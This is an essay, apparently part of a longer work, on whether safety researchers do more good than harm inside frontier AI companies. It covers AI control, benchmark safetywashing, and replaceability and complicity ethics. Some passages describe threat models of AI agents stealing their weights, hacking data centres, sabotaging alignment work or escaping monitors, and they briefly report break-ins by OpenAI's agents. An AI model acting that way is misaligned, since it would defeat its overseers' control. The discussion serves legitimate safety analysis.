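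Neel Nanda's career only partly supports the argument that working inside an AI company gives safety researchers experience they can't get elsewhere. Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours that he joined expecting to be an individual researcher, but took over the team when its leader stepped down a few months later. He could hardly have learned to lead a company's safety team anywhere else. But he trains newcomers mainly through MATS, a mentoring programme separate from DeepMind, and seven of the roughly 50 people he has mentored now work at major AI companies, according to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. People can evidently learn to do this research before they join a company, even if they can't learn to run its safety team.

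### Getting safety measures into a company's systems

Rohin Shah leads the Google DeepMind team that works on the safety and alignment of future, more general AI. In a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he said that his team already had plenty of ideas and that the harder part was getting them into Gemini. The model has to follow instructions, run fast, speak many languages and meet perhaps a hundred other requirements. A change that makes it safer may make it worse in some way nobody expected, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time.

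Over the previous year or two, Shah's team had come to need more people who would make an obvious improvement work, and fewer who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. He says company safety teams probably have the most influence on what is done, technically, to make AI systems safe. Shah runs such a team, so one would expect him to rate its work highly, but his account of Gemini explains why a published discovery may never reach the product.

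The outside research Shah found most useful was Redwood Research's work on AI control. It distinguishes models that a developer trusts from those it does not, and offers ways to evaluate how well monitoring works. DeepMind had always planned to monitor its systems, but Redwood's work changed how Shah thought about doing it. DeepMind's staff still had to apply Redwood's ideas.

This shows that somebody inside the company has to do the work, but not that the person must be worried about AI. A good engineer who thinks the dangers are exaggerated can install a safeguard if her manager asks her to. When Anthropic transferred staff in 2026, it relied on people it already employed. The case for having someone who cares about the danger is stronger at a company whose managers would never ask for safeguards.

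In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control at Redwood, imagines an AI developer in a great hurry. Its leaders sometimes talk about the risks of AI but don't take seriously the possibility that their own models are misaligned. Ten employees do take it seriously. They can't stop a release, but the company lets people start projects without much permission, and leaving the ten alone is less trouble than firing them.

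Shlegeris gives safety staff inside a company three jobs. They can collect concrete evidence of danger, which may persuade their managers to care more about it. They can install safeguards that make a model less likely to escape or do serious damage. They can also do alignment research, aiming to produce a model that people could reasonably trust to make decisions in their place.

Any safeguard has to be cheap and make almost no extra work for colleagues, who would otherwise get it removed. It can be complicated as long as only the ten have to deal with that. Shlegeris therefore wants researchers elsewhere to develop methods that a tiny team could use. If other companies are more careful, they can do the research that benefits everyone, while the ten focus on preventing their own employer from causing a disaster. He thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk from such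 a company.

Readers of *Ten people on the inside* doubted that the ten would get so far. One, drawing on experience at Google, thought they could do almost nothing useful without making someone else's work harder, except perhaps checking the company's own use of AI after the fact. Others expected the company to keep its teams apart, or to stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because such people cause trouble. A defender of the idea conceded that at least some of the ten would need political skills that are rare among safety researchers.

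They also disagreed about how much computing power the ten would get. Shlegeris sometimes imagines 3% of the company's total. An equal share for ten out of 1,000 researchers would be 1%, and the reader with experience at Google guessed that they would get only about 0.3%. At a company that spends $4 billion a year on computing power, 3% is $120 million and 0.3% is $12 million. The smaller sum could still pay for useful work, as that reader agreed.

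Nobody has tested the scenario, but if Shlegeris is right, the first few safety staff at a company matter far more than those who join later. The discussion under his essay makes this point about Anthropic, where so many people would already try to install reasonable safeguards that one more would add much less.

Suppose a company's systems have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The first ten safety staff cut this to 8%, and the next hundred cut it to 7%. On average, each of the first ten removes 0.2 percentage points of risk, while each of the next hundred removes only 0.01. If every employee also adds 0.02 points of risk by helping the company move faster, each of the first ten still lowers the risk by 0.18 points on net, but each of the next hundred raises it by 0.01.

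A safety researcher's work may be worth most at the most careless company, but managers there are also the most likely to ignore it. At a careful company she will get more support, but she is less likely to achieve something that nobody else would have.

### When safety work also improves the product

Nanda disagrees with people who criticise safety research for making models better. He thinks research that doesn't make models better is probably bad safety research, with some exceptions, such as tests of what models can do. Safety research aims to produce models that do what people want, and customers want such models too. Models that make things up or cheat on their tasks are already less useful as products. Nanda still distinguishes work that helps safety more than it helps general capabilities from work that does not.

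By Nanda's argument, a company is more likely to use a researcher's results because it has a commercial reason to. But that also gives the company a reason to pay for the work even if she doesn't do it. The same problem arises when a charity funds research that companies would have funded themselves. Nanda is right that a better product doesn't prove the research was harmful, but the harm could still be large. How large depends on how much sooner the improvement brings dangerous systems and how much safer it makes them.

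### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, where he had spent almost seven years, much of it studying how AI might cause a catastrophe. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explains that he was joining Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution, or model spec, which sets out how Claude should behave. He thought this might be the best way for him to help, but he wasn't sure and expected to learn more by trying it.

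Carlsmith considers the objection to this particular job that most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from models that disobey their instructions, which better instructions wouldn't fix. It is easy to write "do not take over the world" but hard to build a system that reliably obeys. He has some sympathy with this objection, but replies that a model could also cause a catastrophe by obeying, as King Midas suffered by getting exactly what he had asked for. Many cases may also fall between obedience and disobedience, and what the instructions say may affect how well training can make a model follow them.

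The document also matters for dangers other than misalignment, such as people trying to use AI to seize power. Carlsmith expected it to matter in ways he couldn't foresee, and thought his background suited him to the work. He had written about AI development from a distance for years, and at Anthropic he could find out what his plans for alignment would look like in practice and work with the people most likely to carry them out. This is a better argument from practical experience than the one Rogero attacks, because someone who can already do good research may still know little about how a frontier company makes decisions.

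Carlsmith puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's entire future at 10% or more. He thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing or helping to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and he writes that everyone who works there should face this directly. He believes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

He also does not think any developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could, and it made him more pessimistic. He describes the plan as getting lucky or having AI solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean that aligning superintelligence turns out not to need big scientific advances in a short time.

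Without that luck, people would have to use less powerful AI to make the advances for them. They would have little experience with these systems and would find it harder and harder to check the systems' work, which some of the systems might be sabotaging. Commercial and political pressure would leave little time, and nobody could correct a serious enough mistake. Carlsmith thinks this approach might succeed, but that nobody should bet everyone's lives on it.

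He went anyway because he thought Anthropic probably does more good than harm. It can study frontier models and publish what it finds, set an example of good practice, and support regulation. When he imagines the industry without Anthropic, he feels worse about the future. He admits that this thought experiment can mislead, because Anthropic's staff would be doing something else if the company did not exist. He is also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic to do the right thing when that would severely damage its business. He might still have joined a company that was harmful overall if his own work there did good.

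Some people think that those who want to restrain AI development should work outside the companies. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but argues that a pause mostly buys time, which somebody has to use to learn how to make AI safe. He adds that companies can help bring about restraint, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger. He accepts that too many safety researchers may already work at Anthropic, and that by joining he makes this worse. He negotiated terms for his public writing before he started and said he would leave if he concluded he had made a mistake.

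None of this contradicts the four premises. Someone can believe that a company may cause a catastrophe and join it to make that less likely. But Carlsmith's view depends heavily on the claim that others would build superintelligence anyway. He doesn't think new medicines or economic growth currently justify the risk of building it, and the only viable defence he sees for trying is that someone else may do it first. That defence would disappear if governments could ensure that nobody did, and he thinks Anthropic should be ready to take part in such an effort. He also writes that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if no other company does, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

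## Whether safety work inside companies makes things worse

Carlsmith joined Anthropic to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, but some critics think that safety staff increase it, even if their research succeeds. Remmelt Ellen, who wants society to restrict AI companies, argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that a technical safety researcher at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic should expect to do more harm than good.

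Critics describe three ways safety work inside AI companies could make things worse. It can improve a company's products, which bring in revenue that funds more powerful models. It can make the company look responsible, which helps it recruit, sell and lobby. It can also prevent small accidents that would have pushed governments to act.

### Better products and faster development

The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing. At this stage it may respond to a question with more questions, because many web pages continue that way. Developers therefore usually train the model to imitate good answers written by people.

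People then compare the model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to score them. In the usual version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If the reward model scores A one point higher than B, the predicted chance that people will choose A is about 73%. The developer then trains the language model to score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. The penalty makes the language model less likely to produce strange text that happens to get a high score.

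This process trains the model to do whatever the raters like. It can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but also to write better emails and software. And it can reward answers that only look correct.

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017. After ChatGPT made the method famous, he defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought researchers would struggle to make progress on harder alignment problems until someone had tried the simple solution and seen how it failed. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also use many of RLHF's components.

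Christiano doubted that training models with human feedback had sped up AI very much. He thought training them to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed human feedback sooner or later. His wild guess was that his work at OpenAI, including some on early language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also thought avoiding the method would have had a downside, because people would have underestimated what models could do and progress might have been more abrupt later.

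One critic replied that the method was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. Christiano first rejected this figure, but accepted it when he learned that the critic put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. An extra $10 billion is only 2 to 5% of that, which Christiano thought might bring powerful AI one or two weeks closer.

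The critic guessed that money attracted by ChatGPT sped up the arrival of dangerous AI three to five times as much as other AI investment. On Christiano's estimate, that would mean dangerous AI arrives three to ten weeks sooner. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies far more than this.

They still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from human feedback. Christiano gave more credit to the convenient chat format and to progress that people hadn't noticed. He saw only a modest difference between two earlier OpenAI models, one trained to imitate highly rated answers and the other trained with a reward model, though their training data may also have differed. The critic's best example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he considered too badly behaved to be a viable product. He believed Microsoft had trained it without human feedback,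 but he was guessing as an outsider.

Christiano also argued that losing a week mattered little in 2018, when few people were doing anything to reduce the risks. That defence is weaker for similar work in 2026, because many more people now work on safety and regulation.

*The case for stopping AI safety research*, a short post from 2024, extends the complaint to the whole field. According to the post, safety researchers do developers a huge economic service and speed up capabilities. It proposes stopping the research or moving it in-house under strict security. The second option would keep safety jobs at the companies but prevent rivals from using the results.

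A commenter under the post argues from the number of researchers in each field. In the commenter's example, there are 1,000 capabilities researchers and 100 equally able safety researchers. If all 100 switched to capabilities, they would speed up that research by less than 10%, so the accidental help they give now should be smaller still. If they instead stopped publishing and this halved their progress, the loss to safety research would be much larger, at 50%.

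This is a good argument against assuming that safety research mainly helps capabilities. But a few people can have a large effect if they solve the problem that is keeping customers away, and critics say human feedback did that. The argument also assumes that the safety research is valuable. If it solves only minor problems, even a small acceleration in capabilities could outweigh its benefits.

80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance. It thinks that training larger models speeds up AI progress the most, and that improving a model afterwards speeds it up less, though better products attract investment. That ranking dates from 2024. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run on safety grounds, so later stages of training may now matter more. 80,000 Hours generally advises against work that mainly speeds up progress,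 but it allows exceptions.

Ellen adds that safety researchers do not control how a company uses their work. Managers can move them to product development, and researchers who refuse risk losing their jobs. Their findings about dangerous abilities may also give colleagues ideas for new ones. Joe Rogero fears that developers will use interpretability to train models more efficiently. Anthropic's transfers in 2026 show how easily a company can reassign its staff, although those moved people from building models to safety.

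### Making a company look safe

Ellen's argument about reputation depends on his view that safety researchers can't keep up with the company's other engineers. While the researchers look for general methods of containing a model, the engineers make it more complex and connect it to more of the outside world. He concludes that safety teams improve a company's image more than its safety, and that fewer people therefore campaign to restrict it. Rogero similarly thinks most safety work at the companies enables or excuses further scaling and leaves the hard problems of alignment unsolved.

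Rogero's test is whether a company would notice that its safety efforts were failing and stop until it understood more. He thought every major company failed it. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 to halt training and abandon GPT-6.1 Astra are evidence against such a broad verdict, though some of those halts came only after break-ins by its agents.

Ellen also objected to 80,000 Hours advertising jobs at the companies, including some in product engineering and IT support. It removed one job he had flagged, but replied that even a non-safety role could be the best career step for some readers. A commenter asked whether an organisation known for helping people do good was lending the companies its reputation.

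Another commenter argued that one person's refusal would barely weaken the company's image and would leave it with staff who care less about safety. Ellen replied that people shouldn't consider only individual choices, because the public would notice if the whole AI safety community stopped recommending these jobs. This is a stronger argument for changing what 80,000 Hours recommends than for turning down a particular job.

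Researchers have tested whether a company can claim progress on safety when it has only made its models more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "safetywashing" mainly for this kind of misrepresentation. This research does not measure the broader effect, which is how many recruits, customers or political favours a company gains from its safety team.

Researchers scored 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading. They used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to combine these scores into a single ability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results. They then checked how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by ability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of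 the other.

The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety test that correlates with them about as strongly may be little more than another ability test. The researchers counted any correlation below 40% as low. In the results below, a higher score on a safety test always means a safer model.

| What the test is meant to measure | Test | Correlation with general ability |
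|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Knowing everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Treating social groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
| Knowing how likely its answers are to be right | Root mean squared calibration error | 20% |
| Resisting attempts to make it break its rules | Three jailbreak tests | −28% to −43% |
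| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and hacking | WMDP | −81% to −88% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests closely tracked general ability. A company could therefore raise its score for truthfulness or moral knowledge by training a bigger model, but that model would also tend to be more sycophantic and have more knowledge that could help an attacker.

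A company might mislead people in this way without intending to. Calibration, for example, means that a model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, mixes calibration with accuracy. Suppose one model says it is 50% sure of every answer and gets half of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better. A second model says it is 95% sure and gets 90% right. It is overconfident, but its score is

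0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.95² ≈ 0.09.

The second model scores better because it answers more questions correctly. Ren and colleagues found that, across chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the measure that isolates calibration.

They also criticised Google DeepMind for presenting results from part of BBQ, a bias test, as a safety measure. Each question in that part contains enough information to answer it, and the test's creators had included the part only for comparison. Scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with general ability.

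A high correlation suggests that a safety property will improve as models become more capable, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere. The property can still be important, since people need models to tell the truth, for example. The study compared different models, so it did not directly measure how much a safety technique improves a given model. All of its models date from 2024 or earlier.

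Later studies found weaker links between ability and safety when they tested how models behave. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models tend to do as agents, found a correlation of only about 10% between safety and general language ability scores. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −44% between ability and safety on misalignment tests in its first 21 models. Across 40 models it was −16%, with a margin of error that still included −44%. Within individual companies, the correlation was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

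These results make it less likely that a developer can improve every safety score just by building a stronger model. But a test that is independent of ability may still measure safety badly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed about 210 tests and found that only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard, and that 68% covered only single exchanges with a model, although many real dangers develop over a longer task.

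Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who publishes a new safety test report its correlation with general ability. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used their data and code in an analysis of nine benchmarks that it calls "safetywashing-proof". A safety researcher who develops such tests can make it harder for her employer to exaggerate its progress. But bad results for a whole set of tests could also become an excuse to do less testing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) acknowledges this risk in its own findings about safety benchmarks.

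### Preventing warning signs

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, the September 2026 post that made the earlier argument about charities replacing company money, also argues that safety work can hide warning signs. Accidents make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, which leads to more safety work or regulation. Accidents then become less common, so people worry less and put in less effort. The author compares this to lighting a fire in a room with a thermostat, where the heating turns itself down and the room ends up no warmer.

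If AI safety works in the same way, extra work to prevent visible accidents may add little safety in the long run. People also adjust their efforts only to the danger they can see, so if models learn to appear harmless, those efforts could fall while the real danger grows.

The post divides AI development into three phases:

- **Phase 1:** AI systems couldn't take over the world even if nobody used control measures.
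- **Phase 2:** They could take over without control measures, but the measures stop them.
- **Phase 3:** They could take over despite any control measures, so they must already be aligned or willing to accept correction.

Accidents in Phase 1 are the most useful warnings, because people can recover from them. The author would like governments to see serious accidents before Phase 3, such as AI agents stealing their own weights and hacking several data centres before people contain them. This might lead to a treaty. The author would therefore ideally keep control measures inactive in Phase 1 but ready for Phase 2.

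An example with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose that the risk of a later catastrophe is 10%, and that a strong law would cut it to 5%. A serious accident has a 40% chance of happening this year, and if it happens, there is a 50% chance that it leads to the law. The expected risk is then

10% − (0.4 × 0.5 × 5%) = 9%.

If safety staff halve the chance of the accident, the expected risk rises to 9.5%, unless their work also reduces the later danger directly. Their work lowers the expected risk only if it cuts that danger by more than 0.5 percentage points. If accidents lead to the law only 10% of the time, the cut needs to be just over 0.1 points.

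The events of 2026 suggest that accidents change behaviour. After the break-in at Hugging Face, companies spent more on safety and OpenAI delayed training. Governments have responded more slowly, and by early December Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI. Accidents might still help bring about a law, but this record does not justify leaving a known weakness in place in the hope that an accident will lead to one.

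The 2024 post makes the related argument that AI currently fails in obvious ways that people can manage, and that repairing these faults will leave only failures that people cannot understand or foresee. *AI safety a climb to Armageddon*, a philosophy paper, makes a similar argument in more general terms. If a climber is certain to fall, equipment that helps her climb higher only makes the fall worse. Likewise, safety work does harm on balance if AI will inevitably fail, more powerful AI does more damage when it fails, and safety measures let AI become more powerful before it fails.

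The argument still has some force even if failure is not inevitable. Suppose a failure now would do one unit of harm and a failure later would do ten. Safety work that prevents the early failure would then need a more than 90% chance of preventing the later one to be worthwhile. But this assumes that an early failure would prevent the later one. If developers repair the fault and carry on, both failures could happen. An early failure helps only if people learn from it, or if governments respond by restricting AI.

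One reader replied to the 2024 post that engineers usually solve hard problems by solving easier versions first, and that nobody could have landed a rocket on a barge without earlier control systems and experience of how they fail. Ellen answered that anyone who claims they can make a very dangerous system safe has to prove it. The reader agreed that OpenAI would have to prove this for a particular dangerous model, but still expected research aimed at real safety problems to do more good than harm. Another reader wanted researchers to explain more specifically how their work on today's models would lead to safe superhuman AI.

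The September 2026 post's author still wants people who care about catastrophic risks to do safety work inside companies, because others might aim for good scores and cover up problems in ways that produce deceptive AI. Preventing a large accident may also do only slight harm in the model, since smaller warnings might have led the company to prevent it anyway.

The phases are also hard to use as a guide, because nobody knows when Phase 2 will begin. The author thinks it could be soon and admits not knowing how long companies need to install control measures. A company that waits too long could lose control of its models, while one that starts too early might prevent an accident that would have served as a useful warning. Waiting too long is the much worse mistake, so it is better to start early when the timing is uncertain. Letting accidents happen also harms others who never agreed to it,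 such as Hugging Face.

Safety staff can create warnings as well as prevent them. If a monitoring system catches a model trying to escape, the company learns about the danger without anyone getting hurt. The author expects most warnings in Phase 2 to be internal incidents of this kind, but these incidents can influence governments only if the company or its employees report them.

### Which safety work raises these concerns most

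The three arguments apply to different work, so a person who accepts one of them need not reject every safety job.

| Work | Does it improve products? | Does it improve the company's image? | Does it prevent visible warnings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training current models to behave well | Most of all, because customers want this | Yes, especially if the scores track general ability | Yes, until Phase 3 |
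| Interpretability | Possibly, if it leads to more efficient training | Yes, because it looks impressive | Little, unless it helps to correct visible faults |
| Tests for dangerous abilities and misalignment | Little, unless developers use them as targets | Good results help; published bad results can hurt | They reveal problems, but may let the company fix them early |
| Control and security | Somewhat, because customers want reliable agents | Yes | Most of all in Phase 1 |
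| Alignment research for much more powerful AI | Least in the near term | Yes, if the company publicises it | Least |

The best protection against one of these effects can make another worse. If a company keeps its safety research secret, rivals cannot use it to improve their products, but the public has to take the company's word that the research makes anyone safer.

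## If someone else would take the job, and if the employer does harm

A safety researcher may do excellent work at an AI company and still change little, because the company might otherwise have hired someone almost as good. Her counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what happens if she doesn't. Her replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same job if she declined it.

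If someone else would take a job that does good, there is reason to expect less from taking it, since some of the good would have happened anyway. People also use this argument to excuse taking a job that does harm. An engineer may say that his employer will build a dangerous system with or without him, and the employer may say that its rivals will build one whether or not it does.

### What one researcher adds

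In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a charity worker, Sophie, who saves ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned hers down, someone else would take it. If that person would save nine lives a week, Sophie saves only one more by taking the job. MacAskill concludes that many graduates would do more good by taking a well-paid job and giving away much of the salary, because whoever would otherwise take that job would probably donate very little.

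A safety job at an AI company needs a longer calculation, because the candidate and the runner-up may both have other safety work they could do. Suppose a researcher would do 3 units of good at the company, while the runner-up would do 1 unit in the same job. At a non-profit, the researcher would do 2.5 units. Only the relative sizes of these numbers matter.

| What happens to the job and the runner-up | Total if she joins | Total if she declines |
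|---|---|---|
| The runner-up takes the job if she declines, and does nothing useful if she joins | 3 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 |
| The runner-up takes the job if she declines, and does 1 unit elsewhere if she joins | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 |
| The company leaves the job empty if she declines, and the runner-up does nothing useful either way | 3 | 2.5 |

She does the same work at the company in every row, but the better choice changes. If the company would hire the runner-up in her place, she should join only if he would do more than 0.5 units of good elsewhere. If he would do nothing useful elsewhere, she should join only if the company is less than 50% likely to fill the job without her.

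If the runner-up instead takes a job at a university, he displaces somebody there, who may then displace somebody else. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, calls this the Iteration Effect in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012). He argues that it undermines the method of comparing a worker only with her immediate replacement.

The non-profit may also replace the researcher. Suppose that if she joins the company, the non-profit hires someone who does 2 units of good there and would otherwise have done nothing useful. In the first row of the table, the total if she joins rises from 3 to 5, while the total if she declines stays at 3.5, so joining goes from 0.5 units worse than declining to 1.5 units better.

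To use real numbers, she would need to know how good the runner-up is, whether the company would hire him, and what he would do if it didn't. She would need to know the same about whoever would replace her at the non-profit. She could ask each employer what it would do without her, though an employer who wants to hire her has a reason to overstate how hard she would be to replace.

It is even harder to estimate how much a given amount of safety work reduces the danger, or to tell whether a particular piece of research reduces it at all. A mistake in that judgment can easily matter more than everything she learns about the other candidates.

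### Why 80,000 Hours distrusts the argument

80,000 Hours promoted the idea of replaceability in its early years and later apologised for how it had done so. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it admitted that it had sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, and that it had used replaceability as a partial defence of jobs that might do harm. It worried that it had put some people off good jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours itself.

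The mistake was to infer "almost no impact" from "less impact than it seems". If a surgeon saves 100 patients and another surgeon would have saved half of them, she has still saved 50 people who would otherwise have died. Similarly, an employee who is responsible for only half of the harm he appears to do may still do a lot of harm.

Workers may also be less replaceable than they assume. An employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary. If it does find someone, its first choice would probably still do the job better, perhaps much better. In its guide to frontier AI companies, 80,000 Hours adds that the companies' high salaries and fast hiring suggest a shortage of talent, so one more able person increases the total work done. It thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor in the decision.

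High salaries also attract many applicants, so the runner-up for a job at a famous company may be excellent. But a company can reject hundreds of people and still be short of staff if its standard is very high. Applicants below that standard don't affect how much difference someone makes by taking the job, because the company would rather leave it empty than hire them.

These points make a safety job look better and a harmful job look worse. If a company's first choice for a job training larger models is a better engineer than its second choice, hiring her will bring dangerous systems sooner. Remmelt Ellen accepts this consequence in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*. He thinks work at these companies does harm, so he would rather see less talented people take the jobs.

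One of Ellen's readers defended taking even capabilities jobs. Someone else would do the work about as well, the reader argued, so an engineer who worries about safety can bring that concern to the company with almost no downside. She may also see more of what the company is building than its safety staff do, and colleagues may find it harder to dismiss a warning from her than from someone whose whole job is safety.

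Her warnings could well be worth something. But the claim that the runner-up would do the job "about as well" leaves out the reasons for thinking she is better at it, and a small difference in speed may matter if the work is dangerous enough. The argument also depends on her warnings changing what the company does, which is much less certain than her contribution to its models.

80,000 Hours also has a moral objection. If a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong for another person to shoot the victim first, even though the victim would have died anyway. Taking a harmful job can also damage a person's character and reputation, or encourage others to take similar jobs.

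### George the chemist

Since at least the 1970s, philosophers have argued about harm that would happen anyway. Glover (1975) considered the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will". He thought most people would not take the excuse very seriously in cases of real harm, but that it is very hard to dispute if one judges actions only by their consequences.

In *Against Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams tells a story from 1973 about George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and can't find a job. His health is poor and his wife has to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George refuses because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples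 and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one with the best consequences overall. They would tell George to accept the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would probably develop more slowly. Williams objects that utilitarians treat this answer as obvious and leave no room for the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than what other people do. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), notes for an ethics course, calls the view he attacks "negative responsibility". On that view, if George refuses, he is responsible for what the keener chemist then does.

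A utilitarian who dislikes this result might reply that George could become miserable in the job, or that other chemists could follow his example. Williams doubts that either consequence changes the answer. George's guilt is only one man's feeling, and a utilitarian would have to call it irrational, because George did the right thing by utilitarian standards. His choice is also too private to influence many people.

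The influence on other people can be greater in AI. Joe Carlsmith published a long explanation of why he joined Anthropic, and some researchers who read it while deciding on their own careers may follow him into jobs that have little in common with his. Williams points out that such imitation is confused, because the second person's situation is different, but that its effects are real.

George's case differs from an AI safety job because George would help only by building the weapon more slowly than his rival would. The better he did the job, the more harm he would do. A safety researcher reduces the danger by doing her job well, so she doesn't have to work half-heartedly or mislead her employer about what she is trying to achieve.

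George would be more like a safety researcher if the laboratory had hired him to keep its poisons from leaking into the nearest town. Residents would have reason to want a good chemist in that job. But the laboratory might not be able to operate without him, and then he would also be helping it make weapons. A safety researcher faces this problem if her work speeds up AI development or makes it easier for the company to release a dangerous model.

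Williams's point about integrity can apply to her too, depending on why she objects to the company. If she opposes it only because it endangers people, a job that reduces the danger serves the commitment behind her objection. But if she believes that no company may impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it, she may feel that working there would betray that belief, even if she made everyone safer.

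### When the people at risk would want her to take the job

MacAskill defends some jobs in harmful industries. In one example, Sophie can earn more as an engineer at a petrochemical company than anywhere else, and she would give away much of her salary. The company's carbon emissions harm everyone slightly. But if Sophie declined, another engineer would cause at least as much pollution and donate less. MacAskill argues that if the people harmed by climate change understood this, they would all ask her to take the job.

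He compares her to Jim, another of Williams's characters, who visits a South American town where a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself, and the prisoners beg him to accept. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, though not obviously right. If Jim shoots, nobody is worse off than they would have been, and nineteen people live.

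In the petrochemical example, Sophie's employer may pollute more because it hired her. MacAskill assumes in the charity example that she is slightly better at the job than her replacement, and she might also be slightly better at producing oil. He anticipates this objection, arguing that she cares about the harm and might find ways to reduce it, while the typical engineer would not. That may be true, but she would have to prevent more harm than her greater skill adds before she could claim that nobody is worse off.

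A safety researcher is in a better position than Sophie because the researcher's job is itself meant to reduce the harm. If she lowers the chance that AI kills everyone, everyone benefits and would have reason to ask her to take the job. Smaller harms are more complicated, because her work may prevent one attack by AI agents but help the company release a product that criminals use in another attack, on different people.

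For cases where some people do end up worse off, MacAskill relies on the difference between intended harm and harm that is foreseen but not intended. He discusses a pilot who bombs a munitions factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die. The bombing can be justified if the benefit is large enough compared with the harm. But many people think it would be wrong to cause the deaths of 100 civilians to save 101 others.

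Suppose a researcher's safety work lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points, but the help she gives her employer raises it by 0.0009 points. With about 8 billion people alive, she prevents 80,000 expected deaths and causes 72,000. Someone who counts only consequences would tell her to take the job if none of her other options would do more good. Someone who thinks that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it could reasonably tell her not to, because they would want the benefit to be several times as large as the harm.

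MacAskill also uses real people to test the view that nobody should work for an immoral organisation. Oskar Schindler ran factories that supplied the Nazi war effort and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. He deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to support Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by doing this than he would have by refusing.

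These examples show that working for a harmful organisation can be admirable, but not how often it is. Schindler could see that his workers were alive, but a safety researcher can only roughly estimate whether she has reduced the danger. MacAskill himself excludes jobs such as hit man or concentration camp guard, partly because the moral reasons against them are so strong. How strong those reasons are against working at an AI company depends on how likely one thinks the company is to cause a catastrophe.

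### Complicity

A person can share the blame for a wrong committed mainly by others. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin stress that there are many ways to be involved in other people's wrongdoing, and that some are worse than others.

*On complicity and compromise* (2017), a short summary of the book, defines complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong that causes or could cause that wrong. People who plan and carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each bears full responsibility for it. Someone who merely forgives a wrong after it is over is usually less than complicit, because the forgiveness can't have helped cause it.

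Complicity requires that somebody does wrong. If an AI company meets its duty to show that its systems are safe and to do the necessary safety work, there is no breach of that duty for its employees to be complicit in, but they may be complicit if the company trains a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Someone who thinks developers have no such duty will find it harder to explain what a safety researcher could be complicit in.

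Joseph Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* summarises how the two authors combine the factors that determine blame:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

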